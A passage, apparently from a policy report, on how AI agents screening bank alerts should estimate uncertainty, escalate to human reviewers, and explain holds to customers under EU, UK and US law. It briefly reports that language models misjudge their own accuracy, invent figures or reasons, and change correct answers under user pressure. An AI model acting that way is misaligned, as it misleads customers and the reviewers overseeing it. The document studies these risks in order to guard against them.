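The hypothetical bank with a million customers has 9.5 true sanctions alerts and 10,000 false ones. An agent that gave every alert a 0.1% probability of being true would be useless, because it would rate the listed person and the innocent shop owner the same. Yet it would be almost perfectly calibrated, because the true share is 0.095%, and its Brier score would be 0.0009, which looks excellent.

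Now suppose a second agent gives a probability of 50% to 19 alerts, including all the true ones, and 0% to the rest. Reviewers would check 19 alerts instead of 10,000 and miss no one, yet the agent's Brier score would be 0.0005, and most reports would round away the improvement. The bank should therefore compare each agent's score with that of an agent that gives every alert the base rate. The second agent halves that baseline error, while the first doesn't reduce it.

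Because real cases are rare, it also takes many investigations to check a low probability. The threshold for freezing in the shop owner's case was 0.2%. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% of the alerts an agent clears are real, a bank would have to investigate about 1,500 randomly chosen cleared alerts and find no real case.

### Four reasons for doubt

A probability of 3% doesn't show why the agent is unsure, and the reason determines who can help. The responses below are a proposal.

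| Reason | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A missing fact | The list gives a birthplace, but the bank has none for the customer | Ask the customer, or whoever holds the fact |
| Conflicting facts | The customer's passport and account application give different birthplaces | Investigate which record is wrong |
| An unclear policy | The policy doesn't say whether a nickname counts as a different name | Refer the question to the person who owns the policy |
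| Novelty | The name is in a script on which nobody has tested the agent | Escalate to a human with the right expertise |

Escalating a case with a missing fact achieves little, because the case waits in a queue and the reviewer then has to ask the customer anyway. An unclear policy needs a single ruling, which can settle hundreds of similar alerts. If reviewers each decide for themselves, two customers with the same facts may get different results.

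Novelty is the hardest to detect, since a model can report high confidence in cases it handles badly. Fox Rothschild's *12 myths about automated decision making systems per the EDPS* (2025), a law firm's summary of European guidance, lists as a myth the idea that systems reliably hand over control in unusual situations. Most systems can't accurately detect their own limits, so the bank should also use simple outside checks, such as a rule that escalates any alert involving a script, list or product that its tests did not cover.

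### Methods for deciding what to hand over

Selective prediction lets a model decline to decide when its confidence is low. To set the confidence cut-off, the bank takes past alerts with known outcomes that it did not use in training. For each possible cut-off, it calculates what share of these alerts the model would decide and how often those decisions would be wrong. It then picks the cut-off that lets the model decide the most alerts while keeping the error rate under a chosen limit, with a margin for chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), showed how to set that margin so that the limit holds for new cases with high probability.

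That guarantee assumes that new alerts resemble the old ones, so it can fail when a government lists hundreds of people from a new region or launderers change their methods. It also limits the model's overall error rate, but for sanctions the bank has to limit the share of real cases that the model clears. A model that cleared all 10,000 or so alerts at the invented bank would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time while missing every real case.

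Learning to defer also takes account of how good the reviewers are. The system is trained on the correct outcome of each alert and what a human decided, so it learns both to decide alerts itself and to predict when a human would do better. Suppose a model is right about 70% of alerts involving names in one script, but reviewers who can't read the script are right about only 60%. Selective prediction would pass many of these alerts to the reviewers and make the results worse. A system that had learned to defer would keep them, and the bank could see from the system's records that it needs a specialist.

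*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that its training method finds the best division of work between model and reviewer, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. No bank has unlimited data, and the learned division goes out of date when reviewers leave or become overloaded. The method also requires the true outcomes. If the bank's only record of the correct outcome is the reviewer's decision, the system will learn that reviewers are always right.

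Conformal methods limit how often a certain kind of error happens, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. For sanctions, the bank could have the model score how much each of 99 confirmed matches, none used in training, looks like a match. The bank would then clear a new alert only if it scored lower than all 99. If a new real match comes from the same population, each of the 100 is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance of clearing the new one is 1 in 100.

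Suppose a bank has *n* confirmed matches and permits a miss rate of *α*. It clears an alert only if the alert scores below the *k*-th lowest-scoring match, where *k* is *α*(*n* + 1) rounded down. With fewer than 99 matches and a 1% limit, *k* is zero, so the bank can't clear any alerts.

This limit holds on average over many possible sets of 99 matches. For about one set in twenty, the true miss rate would be above 3%. The limit may not hold for Arabic or Russian names considered separately. The invented bank has too few true alerts to supply 99 confirmed matches, so it would probably have to use synthetic ones. There would then be no guarantee that real sanctioned people, some of whom disguise their identities, would receive scores similar to those of the synthetic matches.

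An agent can also decide to hand over a case partway through its work. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats this as a stopping problem, in which the agent keeps updating its estimate of whether it will succeed and escalates once continuing is likely to lead to a greater loss than handing over. Shaikh proves a limit on the extra loss from using estimated probabilities instead of ideal ones, and this limit halves when the number of labelled practice runs quadruples. The method depends on good calibration, and its main weakness is a prediction that is "confidently wrong", because an agent that is sure of a mistaken identification has no reason to hand the case over.

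### How well language models judge their own accuracy

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on records of real decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest kept a hotel booking. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. In most runs, the researchers also told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule had been on similar cases.

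All the models escalated less as that accuracy rose, but the accuracy at which they escalated half their cases varied widely. It was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. On the fitted trend, two other models would have escalated more than half their cases even at 100%. Model size did not predict how often a model escalated, so a bank that switches to a newer model could see its reviewers' queue suddenly grow or empty.

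The researchers then withheld the accuracy figure and calculated the accuracy implied by each model's escalations. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated overall, with an implied accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%. But its implied accuracy was 38 points too low on one type of loan application and 27 points too high on one type of online comment. A bank therefore needs a separate reliability table for each kind of alert and each major group of names.

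Some models made better decisions about when to escalate if they were told how bad a wrong action was and could reason at length. When a wrong action counted as four times as bad as an escalation, the small Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62% of the time. Telling it this ratio or letting it reason at length barely changed the figure, but doing both raised it to 79%. The same combination raised GPT-5-mini from 65% to 87%.

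Further training made Qwen's choices almost perfect, as long as the prompt included the accuracy figure. Without it, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and was right only 48% to 68% of the time at the same cost ratio. It had learned when to escalate at a given accuracy, but not how to estimate its accuracy. A bank using such a model should supply the figure from its own test results.

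These models were far from the strongest of late 2026, and screening is harder than any of these tasks. At the highest cost ratio in the study, a model should escalate when its confidence is below 98%. In the shop owner's case, an agent has to distinguish 97.2% confidence that the owner is innocent from 99.8%, and none of the experiments tested whether a model can do that.

More recent models still differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, asks them factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. In autumn 2026, the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026)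 reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November.

Some of the high rates are improvements. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the 51% and 59% aren't directly comparable.

Recalling more facts doesn't stop a model from guessing. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right in the October version of the test, more than any other model at that time. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it must have got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's results imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong.

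The test measures recall from memory, whereas a screening agent should work from the case file. An agent with a habit of guessing may fill a gap in the file, for example by supplying a birthplace that the list doesn't give. Software can catch many of these guesses by rejecting any fact the agent can't trace to a record.

### The limits of reviewers' time

Ten reviewers who each handle three cases an hour for six hours can clear 180 cases a day. If an agent escalates 1,000 cases on Monday morning and nothing else arrives, the last customers will wait until the following Monday. If these are sanctions alerts like those at the invented bank, about 999 of the 1,000 people are innocent.

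If the agent escalated 1,000 cases in one day and the bank's reviewers cleared 180 a day, about 190 customers would still be waiting after four and a half days. In the previous section's example, a hold that long did as much harm as a wrong freeze. If the agent escalated 1,000 cases every day, the queue would grow by 820 a day and reach 4,100 after one working week, about 23 days of work at the same rate. The bank would need 56 reviewers to keep up.

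Asking reviewers to work faster would leave them less time to notice errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends limiting reviewers' workload for each shift and giving them no other tasks while they review, in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist doesn't bind banks, but its advice applies equally well to them.

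The bank can reduce the queue more safely by having the agent ask for missing facts before it escalates. Before launch, the bank should run the agent on past alerts and count the escalations. The EDPS advises against using a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm. That doesn't rule out an agent that hands over difficult cases by design, but one that escalates five times as many cases as reviewers can handle isn't ready for use.

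### Reviewers who agree with the machine

Even a reviewer with enough time may accept a wrong recommendation, a tendency called automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%, so experience reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

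People can also miss a problem because an automated system did not report it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), had students monitor a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events, compared with 59% for students whose aid failed to report those events. A compliance reviewer could overlook a conflicting birthplace if the agent's summary left it out. Neither experiment involved compliance staff, so the size of the effect in screening is unknown.

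Agreement rates don't measure whether reviewers are thinking for themselves. If an agent is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything will also be right 98% of the time. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the EDPS checklist, notes that when reviewers almost never override a system, it could be because the system performs very well or because they rely on it too much. It adds that reviewers may have to justify disagreeing with a system more thoroughly than agreeing with it. A bank could remove that incentive to agree by requiring equally detailed written reasons for both.

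The checklist suggests more direct tests. Managers can plant cases with known errors, if this harms nobody, and record how often reviewers catch them. They can also have reviewers decide some cases without the system's help. For decisions with serious effects, such as withdrawing someone's funds, the checklist calls for at least two people to review the case independently. The second reviewer adds little if both have seen the agent's recommendation, because they may make the same mistake.

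For a proposed freeze or closure, the reviewer could therefore record a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation. This would take more time, so the bank should reserve it for decisions that do the most harm when wrong.

### What a handover file should contain

A reviewer with 20 minutes per case shouldn't have to spend 15 of them reconstructing what the agent did. The system Torres and colleagues designed for money-laundering alerts cites evidence for its claims and gives the reviewer a confidence level and suggested next steps. It lists contradicting or missing evidence separately from the evidence that supports its recommendation, and shows which small changes to the facts would change that recommendation.

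The file below adapts that design to the shop owner and adds the effect on the customer, which the original leaves out.

| Part of the file | What it would contain for the shop owner |
|---|---|
| Question | Is the owner the person on the sanctions list? |
| Evidence for a match | Similar name and same birth year, with links to the list entry and the customer record |
| Evidence against | Nothing that rules out a match |
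| Missing fact | The owner's birthplace, which the list gives for the listed person |
| Steps so far | The agent asked for a passport at 10:15 and has had no reply |
| What would change the result | A different birthplace would support release. The same one would make a match much more likely |
| Effect on the customer | 4,200 euros on hold since 9:00, with wages due on Friday |
| Deadline | Goes to a senior reviewer at 9:00 tomorrow if still unresolved |
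| Recommendation | Keep the hold and phone the owner. The estimated chance of a match is 2.8% |

The recommendation comes last so that the reviewer reads the evidence first. The probability should come with evidence of its past accuracy, such as how many earlier alerts with similar ratings were real, because a bare "2.8%" looks more precise than it is. The file should also leave out sensitive information that the decision doesn't require, such as the owner's medical payments, which have no bearing on whether the names match.

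### "Meaningful human intervention" in EU law

The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation lets banks use automated systems, including AI, to make decisions. But for certain decisions, the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) requires "meaningful human intervention to ensure the accuracy and appropriateness" of the result. Paragraph 5(b) lists three kinds:

- whether to enter into, refuse or maintain a business relationship with a customer
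- whether to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, meaning one outside such a relationship
- whether to increase or decrease the checks that the bank makes on a customer

The rule applies from 10 July 2027. Article 76 doesn't define "meaningful", but authorities and courts have considered a similar question under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, explains that under EU guidelines the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider information besides the machine's output. The Spanish data protection authority's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* adds capacity, diligence and independence to the qualities worth examining.

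*Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) describes several cases in which authorities examined whether humans meaningfully reviewed automated results. A Portuguese university wanted software to score students' likelihood of cheating in exams, with professors making the final decision. The data protection authority objected that the professors had no criteria for interpreting the scores, so they might routinely confirm them. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's dismissal of four drivers after automated fraud checks. Uber said that staff in Kraków had reviewed the cases, but it couldn't show what they had done.

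By contrast, the Spanish authority found that Caixabank's decisions on credit and prices were not automated. Employees used customer profiles but made the decisions themselves. The authority still fined the bank €6 million over transparency and consent.

For each covered decision, a bank should therefore be able to show what the reviewer looked at and why they agreed or disagreed with the agent. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each file and has no power to release a payment would probably not meet the standard.

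### When a score is already the decision

The EU's highest court rejected the argument by SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. In that case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. A bank might similarly argue that its agent only makes recommendations and that a human always decides.

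Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) sets out three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. A credit score can meet all three if it "plays a determining role" in whether the person gets credit. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

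Such a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The court reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could avoid these rules even though its score had largely determined the outcome. The applicant also couldn't have got a proper explanation from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

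It is less clear how far this applies inside a single bank. The court relied partly on the gap created by having two separate companies, whereas a bank that runs its own agent holds the score and makes the final decision. Mike reads the judgment more broadly, as covering any automated result that substantially shapes the outcome when the later human review is only nominal. This reading goes beyond the facts of the case, but it fits the court's concern that firms could evade the rules by splitting a decision into stages. A bank whose reviewers freeze nearly every account the agent recommends freezing should expect a challenge and have evidence that those reviewers catch the agent's mistakes.

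A short hold is less likely to count as a significant effect. Mike recounts that in 2021 a Dutch court declined to apply Article 22 to Uber's temporary suspensions of drivers flagged for fraud, because the suspensions were reversible. A one-day hold on one payment resembles those suspensions, but repeated holds could add up to a significant effect. An open-ended freeze that leaves someone unable to pay rent would be much harder to call minor.

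### Whether clearing an alert is a covered decision

Article 76(5)(b), the anti-money-laundering rule, doesn't mention clearing alerts. Article 22 of the GDPR probably doesn't cover clearances, because they usually help the customer. But Article 76(5)(b) covers favourable decisions as well as harmful ones, including decisions to accept a customer or reduce checks, so a bank can't assume that a clearance falls outside it just because nobody would complain.

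Treating every cleared alert about an existing customer as a decision to "maintain" the relationship seems too broad a reading. Most alerts concern a single payment or a resemblance between names, and clearing them leaves the relationship as it was. If every clearance needed a human, the invented bank's ten reviewers would take about 56 working days to get through its 10,000 false alerts. Nonnemann observes in *How the EU's new AML regulation will change personal data processing* that large institutions can no longer realistically review every customer or transaction by hand. This difficulty doesn't settle the legal question, but it makes it less likely that lawmakers intended the broad reading.

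Whether clearing an alert counts as a decision probably depends on what happens next. If the clearance automatically opens an applicant's account, the agent has in effect decided to enter into a relationship. If it releases a transfer for someone without an account, the agent has in effect decided to carry out an occasional transaction. If it moves a customer to a lower risk category, the agent has reduced the checks on that customer. In each case, the reasoning in SCHUFA supports treating the clearance as the real decision, even if it is labelled a preliminary step in the bank's software.

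The shop owner already has an account, and clearing the alert would only release one payment. On this reading, the agent could clear the alert without a human under Article 76(5)(b), as long as doing so didn't change the owner's level of checks. The rule doesn't apply yet, no court has tested it, and a regulator could take a stricter view.

Until there is guidance, a bank could label each clearance by its consequences and send any that trigger a listed decision to a human. For those cases, having people write the agent's rules or inspect a sample of its work afterwards would probably not be enough. In a 2021 decision about the delivery company Foodinho, which Mike also describes, the Italian data protection authority found that the system's individual decisions did not become human ones because employees had configured it manually.

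## What the agent may tell the customer

When a bank stops a payment, the customer needs to know what happened and how to fix it. Some laws require the bank to explain its decision, while others forbid it to reveal that it has reported the customer to the authorities. These duties conflict less often than it might seem, because most alerts never lead to a report, and a bank can tell even a reported customer what it has restricted, which documents to send and how to complain.

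### Rights to an explanation in the EU

The EU regulation that requires human intervention in some decisions also gives customers the right to get an explanation of a bank's automated decisions about them and to challenge the result. This right, in Article 76(5)(c), applies from July 2027. It isn't limited to a short list of decisions, as the human-intervention rule is, so it may cover the hold on the shop owner's 4,200 euros.

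The right to an explanation has an exception "in relation to a report" of suspicion. On a narrow reading, the customer can't ask about the report itself but can still ask why the bank restricted the account. On a broad reading, the customer loses the right entirely once a report exists. The narrow reading makes more sense, because under the broad one the customer would learn from a refusal to explain that the bank had filed a report. No court has ruled on this yet.

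The GDPR already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) describes the leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, from the perspective of European consumer groups. A woman wanted a phone contract for a small sum, but an algorithm rated her as financially unreliable. The company that held her data refused to explain the rating, partly because it considered its method a trade secret.

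The EU's highest court ruled that the company had to explain the "procedure and principles" behind her result concisely, in terms she could understand, and in enough detail for her to use her other rights, such as contesting the decision. By that standard, the shop owner should learn that the bank compared its customers' names and birth years with a sanctions list, that the owner's resembled an entry, and that the bank's records couldn't rule out a match. A formula for scoring similar names would not be enough.

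This right might not apply to the shop owner, because a one-day hold may be too minor to count as a significant effect. National laws can also limit this right in order to protect criminal investigations.

The agent should take the reasons it gives a customer from the case file, not from its own account of how it reasoned. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* (Douglas, 2025) warns that after-the-fact explanations of complex models are approximations and may be inaccurate. In OCBC's tests, for example, explanations sometimes exaggerated a factor's importance. A reviewer can also check facts in the case file, such as whether two birth years match, more easily than a model's description of its own reasoning.

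### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will probably add little for these customers. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of significant decisions based on a high-risk AI system, but it doesn't apply where other EU law already provides a right to an explanation, as Article 76 soon will.

The July 2026 amendments kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows, and did not postpone Article 86. But the amended text, the European Union's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, delays the rules on which systems count as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Until then, Article 86 probably has nothing to apply to, although a customer could argue otherwise.

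Even after that date, most screening systems are likely to fall outside it. The Act's list of high-risk systems covers those that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this exemption as covering only systems whose main purpose is fraud detection. A tool that spots forged identity documents would be exempt.

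Anti-money-laundering systems don't qualify for the fraud exemption, but they rarely need it, because the draft guidelines place them outside the high-risk category as long as they don't assess creditworthiness. The same reasoning should apply to sanctions screening, which the fraud passage doesn't mention. If a bank used one agent both to judge laundering alerts and to set overdraft limits, that could make the whole system high-risk. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) points out that the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's highest court can settle what the AI Act means.

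### Britain's rule on account closures

*The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (HM Treasury, 2025) require banks in Britain to give reasons when they close an account, but not when they hold a payment or freeze funds. A bank that closes an account opened on or after 28 April 2026 must normally give at least 90 days' written notice. The notice must explain the reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them, and describe how to complain to the bank and to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

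Banks previously had to give two months' notice before closing an account, but didn't have to give a reason. The Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) says that this left people too little time to find another bank, and that few were likely to understand why theirs had dropped them. Customers with older accounts may still be in that position. Which?'s *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account* reports that each bank can decide whether to extend the new terms to them. Larger businesses can also agree in their contracts to give up these protections.

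The rule has a large exception for suspected crime. A bank doesn't have to send any notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used, is using or will use the account in connection with serious crime. The Treasury first proposed requiring a reasonable belief, but lowered the standard after firms objected that a reasonable belief would be too hard to establish. Banks can also skip the notice if they can't complete their identity checks or if immigration law requires the closure. A customer whom the bank wrongly suspects of serious crime may therefore get no warning or explanation.

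The rule gives more protection against de-risking. DLA Piper's *Terminating payment services* (2025) notes that none of the exceptions covers credit or reputational risk. If a bank drops a pawnbroker because pawnbrokers cost too much to check, it must give that reason and 90 days' notice, unless an exception applies, such as having grounds to suspect this particular pawnbroker.

The first months in force provide little evidence of whether the rule works. It covers only new accounts, and even a bank that gave notice on the first day couldn't have closed the account until 27 July. Starling Insights' *ICYMI* (2026), published ten days earlier, describes the requirements but no results. The FCA has since updated its guidance to match the requirements, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA updates payments and e-money approach document to reflect new rules*.

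Which? reports that the ombudsman received 3,858 complaints about closed or refused accounts in 2023/24, up from 2,683 a year earlier, and upheld 36% of them, up from 27%. Complaints then levelled off at around 4,000. These figures provide a baseline for later comparison, but clearer reasons could lead more customers to complain, so the number could rise at first even if banks are making better decisions.

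### What the secrecy laws forbid

Secrecy protects investigations, because a suspect who learns of a report may move money or destroy evidence. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) adds that disclosure could discourage firms from reporting and endanger the people who file reports. The American, British and EU bans on disclosure differ in scope.

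| Place | What the bank must not reveal | What it can usually still say |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A suspicious activity report, or anything that would reveal that one exists | The facts behind the decision, including dates, amounts and parties, and that suspected fraud or other suspicious activity may be the reason |
| Britain | A report or a laundering investigation, if revealing it is likely to prejudice an investigation | What it has restricted, ordinary questions about payments, and reasons that don't point to a report |
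| EU | That it has sent or will send a report, or that an analysis of possible laundering is under way or may follow | What it has restricted, which documents it needs and how to complain |

The American ban on revealing a report leaves the most room for explanation. FinCEN and four banking regulators issued a statement in September 2026, after banks asked what they could tell customers during fraud investigations. The statement lists messages that would not normally reveal a report. A bank may tell a customer that it has restricted or closed an account because of suspected fraud, ask where money came from, or warn that the customer may be acting as a money mule. Someone who knows the reporting rules might guess from these facts that a report exists, but FinCEN holds that the facts alone don't reveal it.

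The statement doesn't require banks to explain anything, and they still have to judge each message individually. But *Permission to Speak (and a Reason To)*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley, argues that banks can no longer use secrecy as their reason for saying nothing. A bank that gives a customer no explanation may now find its silence harder to defend to an examiner or a court.

The British ban on tipping off, in the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, applies only to disclosures likely to harm an investigation, so a bank can normally tell a customer that a payment is late or ask what it was for. The notice rule for account closures does not apply if explaining the reasons would break another law.

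The EU ban on tipping off customers applies earlier in a case than the American one. It currently takes effect through national laws based on a 2015 directive, which a new regulation will replace in July 2027. The ban covers the bank's analysis of possible laundering as well as the report, and has no express exception for the underlying facts. An American bank could tell a customer that it had limited an account because of "suspicious activity", but the same sentence could be an offence in an EU country. An agent that works in several countries needs separate approved wording for each.

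### What the agent can say in each kind of case

The proposed table below sorts cases by how much the agent can explain.

| Case | What the agent can say | What it should leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Possible sanctions match | The customer's name resembles one on a sanctions list, and a document may settle the matter | Which detail on the document will decide it |
| Fraud hold where the customer may be the victim | Which payment the bank has stopped, and why it looks like a known scam | The fraud score and private facts about the recipient |
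| Fraud hold where the customer may have received stolen money | Which incoming payment is in question, and what proof of a sale would help | Who complained, and whether a report exists |
| Suspected laundering, with a report filed or under consideration | What the bank has restricted, what to send and when it will review the restriction | The report and, in the EU, any analysis of possible laundering |

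Official guidance supports explaining a possible sanctions match to the customer. OFAC's procedure for checking a match includes asking for identity documents, which is difficult to do without some explanation. OFAC has also long allowed banks to tell customers that they blocked funds because of sanctions rules. However, the agent can describe a name match fully only while the customer's identity is the only question. If the bank also suspects money laundering, it must keep that part of the case secret.

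For fraud holds, FinCEN's list covers warnings about scams and questions about who sent a payment. Britain's rule on delayed payments goes further and normally requires the bank to give its reasons. A partial explanation would have helped the Thai food stall whose customer paid with stolen money. If the owner had known which payment was in question, a receipt for the meal might have resolved the case.

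Fraud cases can also lead to suspicion reports. In the United States, the agent can keep discussing the same facts after a report is made. In Britain and the EU, a lawyer should approve the wording for fraud holds on the assumption that some recipients will have been reported.

### When silence reveals a report

A neutral message reveals that a customer has been reported if only reported customers receive it. Suppose a bank restricts 1,000 accounts in a year and reports 50 of those customers. If it explains the restriction to the other 950 and tells the 50 only that it can't comment, those 50 can work out that they were reported.

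Suppose the bank limits 400 of the 1,000 accounts because of questions about where the money came from, including the accounts of all 50 reported customers. If all 400 customers receive the same message, each has a one in eight chance of having been reported. But the other 350 get less explanation than the law would have allowed. The bank should therefore use neutral wording only for the kinds of restriction that often lead to reports, which don't include the shop owner's name match.

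Where the law allows, the bank can avoid this drawback by giving reported and unreported customers the same factual explanation. FinCEN's statement allows American banks to do this, because filing a report doesn't make the facts secret.

The bank should base the agent's wording on the type of restriction, and choose it before anyone decides whether to file a report. It should also keep any mention of a report out of the records that the customer-facing agent can read, because a language model with access to that information might reveal it under persistent questioning or through small changes in tone.

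Timing can also reveal that a report was filed. If a British bank lifted reported customers' restrictions as soon as the waiting period for official consent ended, the date would be a clue. Every customer with the same kind of restriction should therefore get the same schedule of reviews and updates. For the same reason, the agent shouldn't stop answering questions about a name match when a colleague files a report.

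Customers may also ask whether the bank has reported them. An anonymous training page called *Tipping off* warns that answering "I can't say" implies that it has. That is true if the bank tells everyone else "no", so the agent should give every customer, including the shop owner, the same answer: "We never tell customers whether we have made a report about them."

### Withholding information without lying

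None of the three bans requires a bank to lie, and an agent can keep a report secret without saying anything false. It can leave the report out of its message, but it would be lying if it blamed a technical fault for a deliberate hold.

A false reason also harms the customer. If the shop owner believes there is a fault, they will wait for the bank to fix it instead of sending a passport, and the hold will last longer. They also won't know there is a decision to challenge. The excuse may not protect the secret either, because the owner can ask other customers whether their payments are working.

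A statement can mislead a customer without giving a false reason. The same training page suggests telling the customer that questions are part of "our ongoing customer reviews" when a suspicious transaction prompted them. That wording is deceptive if the bank wouldn't otherwise have asked.

Australia's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, has a better approach. According to Mondaq's *AUSTRAC guidance tipping off*, staff should give customers genuine information about the reason for the contact, without commenting on any suspicion. In one scenario from AUSTRAC's *Tipping off examples*, a customer called Sam brings $150,000 in cash to a credit union, and the teller asks where the money came from. Most firms ask such questions as a standard check whether or not anyone is suspicious, so the question doesn't suggest that the teller suspects Sam. A bank should describe a question as standard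 only if it asks everyone who makes a similar deposit.

A language model may make up a reason when a customer presses for one, so it needs extra safeguards. The bank could give the agent a fixed set of approved reasons and have software block any message whose reason doesn't match the case file. If the agent can't give a reason, it should say that it can't provide more detail. It should never claim that a stated reason is the only one, since it may not know about a separate investigation.

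### Two model messages

The messages below are proposals, and a bank would need legal approval for them in each country. The first is for the shop owner.

> We have held one payment of 4,200 euros to your account since 9:00 today. You can otherwise use your account as normal. Your name is similar to a name on a sanctions list, and we need to check whether you are the person listed. Many people with similar names have done nothing wrong. Please upload a photo of your passport in our app by 17:00 today. If we haven't settled this by 9:00 tomorrow, a senior member of staff will take over, and we will update you by noon. If the hold will stop you paying wages, rent or another urgent bill, please call the number on your bank card. You can complain at any time through the app or by post. We will reply within 15 working days and explain how to take your complaint to the ombudsman.

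The second message is for a customer in an EU country whose account the bank has limited because of a recent deposit. The message is the same whether or not the bank has filed a report.

> We limited your account at 14:00 today. You can still pay rent, household bills and wages, and spend up to 150 euros a week by card. You can't make other payments or withdraw cash. By 17:00 on Thursday, please use our app to upload documents that show where the 6,000 euros paid in on Monday came from, such as an invoice or a sales contract. We will review the limit on Friday and write to you that day, even if nothing has changed. We can't give more detail about our decision. We use this wording for everyone whose account we limit in this way. If you can't pay for something essential, call the number on your bank card. You can complain at any time through the app or by post. We will reply within 15 working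 days and explain how to take your complaint to the ombudsman.

Both messages begin by stating the restriction, which Bank of America's rejection notices left out for months. They contain no links, because criminals send similar messages to steal identity documents. The bank must keep to the dates it gives and send the second message to everyone with the same kind of limit. Otherwise the message would be false, and receiving it could reveal that a report exists.

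### Whether reasons teach criminals the rules

Banks have good reason to worry about explaining too much. Mondaq's *Compliance crossroads*, an article on customers' access to their records, argues that criminals could use a firm's records to "gauge the parameters" of its controls. For example, a launderer who learns that a rule flags deposits above 8,000 euros can deposit 7,900 to avoid it.

This objection is weak against telling the shop owner about the name match, because a listed person can already look up their own entry on the public sanctions lists. It is stronger against revealing which detail will decide the check, because someone with forged papers would then know what to change.

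In the earlier example, if a miss was 500 times as harmful as a wrong freeze, an explanation that let one more listed person in every 100 pass the check would have to prevent about 14 wrong freezes per 100 innocent customers to be worthwhile. If a miss was only 20 times as harmful, the explanation would have to prevent fewer than one per 100.

The agent can avoid most of this risk by asking for a passport without mentioning the birthplace. An innocent customer doesn't need to know which line matters, because the passport shows all of them.

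For laundering alerts, the bank has more to protect because its thresholds are private. The agent can still identify the stopped payment and ask for an invoice without revealing the rule or the score. A bank may have dozens of rules, so a launderer whose payment it stops learns only that some rule may have flagged it. Even if the agent said nothing, a launderer with several accounts could learn something about the thresholds by sending different amounts and seeing which ones get through.

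No public study has measured how much criminals learn from such explanations, or how many innocent customers fail a check because nobody told them what was wrong. The court in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruled that if a company claims an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

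## How an appeal should be heard

Once a bank has explained a restriction, the customer needs a way to get it reversed. A fair appeal lets the customer answer the bank's reasons, puts the case before someone who didn't make the original decision, and repairs the damage if the bank was wrong. An AI agent can gather and check the evidence, but it should not decide the appeal. In experiments, language models often stuck to an answer they had already seen, and often changed a correct answer when a user simply insisted it was wrong.

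### The three-factor test

Courts have worked out the parts of a fair procedure mainly in cases against governments. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A state agency tentatively concluded from medical reports that Eldridge, who received disability benefits, was no longer disabled. It told him this and invited him to supply more information. He disputed one point by letter, and the government then ended his benefits. Eldridge argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before his benefits ended.

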